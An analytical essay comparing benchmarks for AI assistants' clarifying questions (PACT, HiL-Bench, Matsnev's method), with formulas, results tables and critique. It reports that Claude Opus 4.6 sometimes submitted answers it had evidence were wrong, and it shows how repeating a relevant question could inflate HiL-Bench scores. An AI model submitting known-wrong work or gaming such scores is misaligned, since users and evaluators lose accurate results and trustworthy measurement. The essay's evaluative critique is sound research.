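*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that helps simulated people at home over several days. Each day has 12 hourly steps. In the easier version, the person's intention consists of three object-moving tasks, and the robot sees the first task along with a written description. In the harder version, there are five tasks of any kind, and the robot sees only a video of the first. The robot infers the intention, then the help the person needs, and can ask about either before it acts. It keeps a record of earlier days, so an answer on one day can make a question unnecessary on the next.

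The paper's measure, Clarification Utility, is

U = correct steps / (steps + questions).

Suppose a robot works for ten steps. If it asks nothing and gets eight right, it scores 0.80. If it asks two questions and gets all ten right, it scores 10/12, or 0.83. If it asks three questions and gets all ten right, it scores 10/13, or 0.77, which is lower than the score for asking nothing and getting two steps wrong.

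Another question raises U only if it adds more correct steps than the current value of U. A robot at 0.30 needs more than 0.30 extra correct steps per question on average, while a robot at 0.80 needs more than 0.80. Each question must therefore add more as the robot improves, although answering it takes the person the same effort. If a step comes out right only after two questions, asking them lowers the score of any robot already above 0.50.

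He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure penalizes every question equally. It also penalizes every mistake equally, so fetching the wrong mug counts as much as throwing away someone's post. The paper also defines the question count inconsistently. The formula uses the total number of questions, but the description of the results uses the share of steps with at least one question. Under the second definition, a second question in the same step adds no penalty.

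The researchers compared eight ways of deciding when to ask with several methods that never ask. They plot the results but give no table, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences. Robots that could ask generally identified the person's needs better, especially in the harder version and when the person or the house changed from day to day. The version that chose from a prompt with two worked examples was very accurate but asked the most. Two trained versions did nearly as well or better with fewer questions, and often asked a lot at first and less as they built up a history. A version that reasoned about its uncertainty had some of the best utility scores on later days despite lower average accuracy, because a robot can get a higher U by asking fewer questions even if it makes more mistakes.

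The mere fact that asking helped is weak evidence, because an answer replaces the robot's guess with the truth. Comparing different ways of asking is more informative.

One of the trained versions learned from a different reward. It received 1 for staying silent when that was right and −1 when it was wrong, 1 − c for a necessary question and −c for an unnecessary one. If silence is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2p − 1 for staying silent and 1 − p − c for asking, so asking is better only when p is below (2 − c)/3. Even with no penalty for asking (c = 0), this robot should stay silent once it is more than 67% sure that silence is right, because an unnecessary question loses the point it would have earned by staying silent, even though the help that follows is just as good.

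### HiL-Bench and the share of gaps found

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) score the questions an assistant asks. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and removed or muddled information in each, leaving three to five gaps per task. For example, one database task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", but "quick" is not defined. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

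A language model compares each of the agent's questions with the list of gaps. If the question targets a gap, the agent gets the recorded answer. Otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". Most gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions after seeing only the database task's text, not the database itself, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%.

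The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision P, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall R, the share of gaps found:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that finds four of five gaps with 50 questions has a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. If each gap takes exactly one relevant question, the formula simplifies to 2 × gaps found / (gaps + questions), which has the same form as Clarification Utility. Asking another question raises the score on average if the chance of uncovering a new gap is more than half the current score. An agent with a score of 0.50 should ask when that chance exceeds 25%.

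This design penalises irrelevant questions, but by the printed definition, a relevant question still counts as relevant when it is repeated. Agents could therefore game the score with floods of questions, which Trinh and colleagues say the design prevents. For example, an agent that finds one gap in four with one relevant question and three irrelevant ones scores 0.25, and it could raise this to 0.38 by asking the relevant question ten times.

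When given all the missing information, the four models in the main comparison passed 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the programming tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for it, the best of them passed 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the programming tasks. The table shows the database results for seven models from the longer leaderboard.

| Model | Gaps found | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 | Tasks passed |
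|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 43% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 57% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 44% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 55% | 21% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 69% | 59% | 27% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 43% | 65% | 52% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 32% | 17% |

The pass rate rises with the share of gaps a model finds, and precision hardly affects it. GLM-5.1 asked mostly irrelevant questions and had about half the Ask-F1 of GPT-5.5, yet it passed more tasks. Which model is the better assistant depends on how much irrelevant questions bother the person answering them. On the programming tasks, however, GPT-5.5 passed 32% and no other model passed more than 15%. The leaderboard doesn't cover the strongest models of autumn 2026.

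Claude Opus 4.6 didn't always ask a question when it noticed a problem. In 8 of 20 database failures that the researchers classed as pursuing the wrong objective, it had explicit evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway, even though it could still have asked.

In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues reject any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a sensible default, and they keep only tasks that models pass at most 5% of the time without asking. The benchmark can therefore show whether an agent recognises what it doesn't know, but not whether it guesses sensibly when a gap is too trivial to ask about.

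The researchers also trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on 120 tasks from one domain at a time. It gained 0.3 for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. With four gaps, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a new gap. Precision, recall and the pass rate all improved on 30 held-out tasks. Training on databases also helped with programming, and vice versa.

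This is decent evidence that training can improve the judgement. The reward didn't include completing the task, so the higher pass rate probably came from better questions. But every training task had several gaps, and there were none where asking nothing was best, so the model may have partly learned that something is always missing.

### Deliberately incomplete requests

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) does include complete requests. Matsnev altered half the tasks in two existing benchmarks. In an online shop, a request for a black leather item loses the words "black" and "leather". In a simulated household, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asks about an incomplete request receives the original wording. The score is again an F1, but it counts one decision per task, comparing whether the agent asked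 at any point with whether the request was incomplete.

Agents often report a single confidence level, which can be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague. Matsnev's method has the agent report a separate number for how incomplete the request is, and ask for clarification when that number is at least 0.5. He compared it with two versions that report a single confidence level, on 100 tasks per benchmark with each of five language models. The table shows his results averaged over the models, plus an agent that always asks.

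| Method | Shop: F1 | Shop: tasks completed | Household: F1 | Household: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence level, then forgotten | 0.18 | 10.0% | 0.39 | 41.2% |
| One confidence level, kept in memory | 0.21 | 7.9% | 0.50 | 41.1% |
| Separate number for the request | 0.46 | 10.3% | 0.68 | 37.3% |
| Always asks | 0.67 | – | 0.67 | – |

The separate number clearly helps agents recognise incomplete requests. But half the requests are incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The new method only matches that F1 in the household and falls well short of it in the shop, although one of the five models beat it there. The 73% improvement over the simplest method in the household looks less impressive against this baseline, which Matsnev doesn't report.

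A better F1 didn't reliably lead to more completed tasks either. The household average completion rate fell because of one model, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, whose rate dropped from 54% to 23% while its F1 fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. Matsnev suggests that the extra instructions use up reasoning the agent needs for the task. Across all his benchmarks, completion fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

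The threshold of 0.5 also suits some models better than others. In the household, raising it to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

### One set of results, several rankings

HiL-Bench and Matsnev's tasks are not assistance games. The human only answers questions, and no single reward counts both the finished task and the human's effort in answering. Their scores can therefore rank assistants differently than a shared reward would.

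Suppose an assistant faces ten requests, five of which omit one detail. It always handles complete requests correctly, and it guesses the missing detail correctly in three of the five incomplete ones. If it asks for the detail instead, the answer always lets it handle the request correctly. Each score in the last two columns is the number of correct results minus a fixed amount for each question, as an assistance game might score them. The F1 column applies to both HiL-Bench's formula and Matsnev's because each incomplete request omits only one detail.

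| When the assistant asks | Correct | Questions | Clarification Utility | F1 | Total if a question costs 0.1 | Total if a question costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Only when its guess would be wrong | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Whenever a detail is missing | 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Every time | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

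The silent assistant ranks last by F1 but second by Clarification Utility. The assistant in the second row has the best result under every measure that counts correct work, yet its F1 is lower than that of an assistant that asks every time. It loses points for not asking about the three gaps it could safely fill. Scoring an assistant on whether it matches an annotator's decision to ask, as IGLU does, has the same fault.

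### Limits on comparison

Even with a common score, comparisons between these tests would be unreliable for several reasons. One is that the human in the test often resembles the human in training. PACT's trained robots update every evening on labels from the simulated people's hidden intentions, then help the same kind of simulated people the next day. A real household would have to supply those labels itself. HiL-Bench uses the same answering program for training and testing. The Minecraft study with 16 players is one of the few tests in which an assistant moved from a simulated partner to real ones.

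He et al. cite evidence that PACT's simulated intentions resemble real participants' daily routines, with a similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.55 for generic prompts. This supports PACT's simulation of daily routines, but it doesn't show that the simulated people answer a robot's questions as real people would.

Those answers are nearly always true and complete. PACT's simulated person states the real intention, HiL-Bench returns the exact missing value, and Matsnev's environments restore the original request. In the ten-step PACT example, two questions raised the score from 0.80 to 0.83. If each answer had an 80% chance of fixing its step, the expected score would be 9.6/12, or 0.80, and asking would have no advantage. However, HiL-Bench's answerer recognises only 91% of valid questions. If its errors are independent, an agent that asks four valid questions has a 69% chance of getting all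 four answers at the first attempt.

Most of the goals are also fixed before the assistant starts. HiL-Bench requires every gap to have one objective answer, which excludes anything the person hasn't decided yet. In Matsnev's shop, a request that omits the colour is labelled as missing a preference, but a real customer who asks for a shirt may be happy with any colour. An agent that buys one without asking would then be right but still count as having failed to ask. Matsnev recommends that future tests use naturally ambiguous requests.

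Finally, designers choose the penalty for asking a question, and these penalties vary enormously. The penalty is 25% of the difference between complete failure and complete success in Build What I Mean, and 0.05% of that difference in the breakfast test for REVOIR. In PACT, the penalty for a robot with a score of 0.80 is equivalent to 80% of a correct step. An assistant tuned for one of these penalties could score poorly under another, even if it infers goals just as well.

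Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deal with this by comparing methods across a range of penalties per question, and He and colleagues plot accuracy against question frequency alongside their combined score. Reporting the numbers of correct steps and questions lets readers apply their own penalty. For the robot that gets eight steps right in silence or ten right with three questions, the two options score equally when each question is penalised by two thirds of a correct step. Clarification Utility scores silence higher, but anyone who would penalise a question by less than two thirds of a step should prefer that the robot ask.
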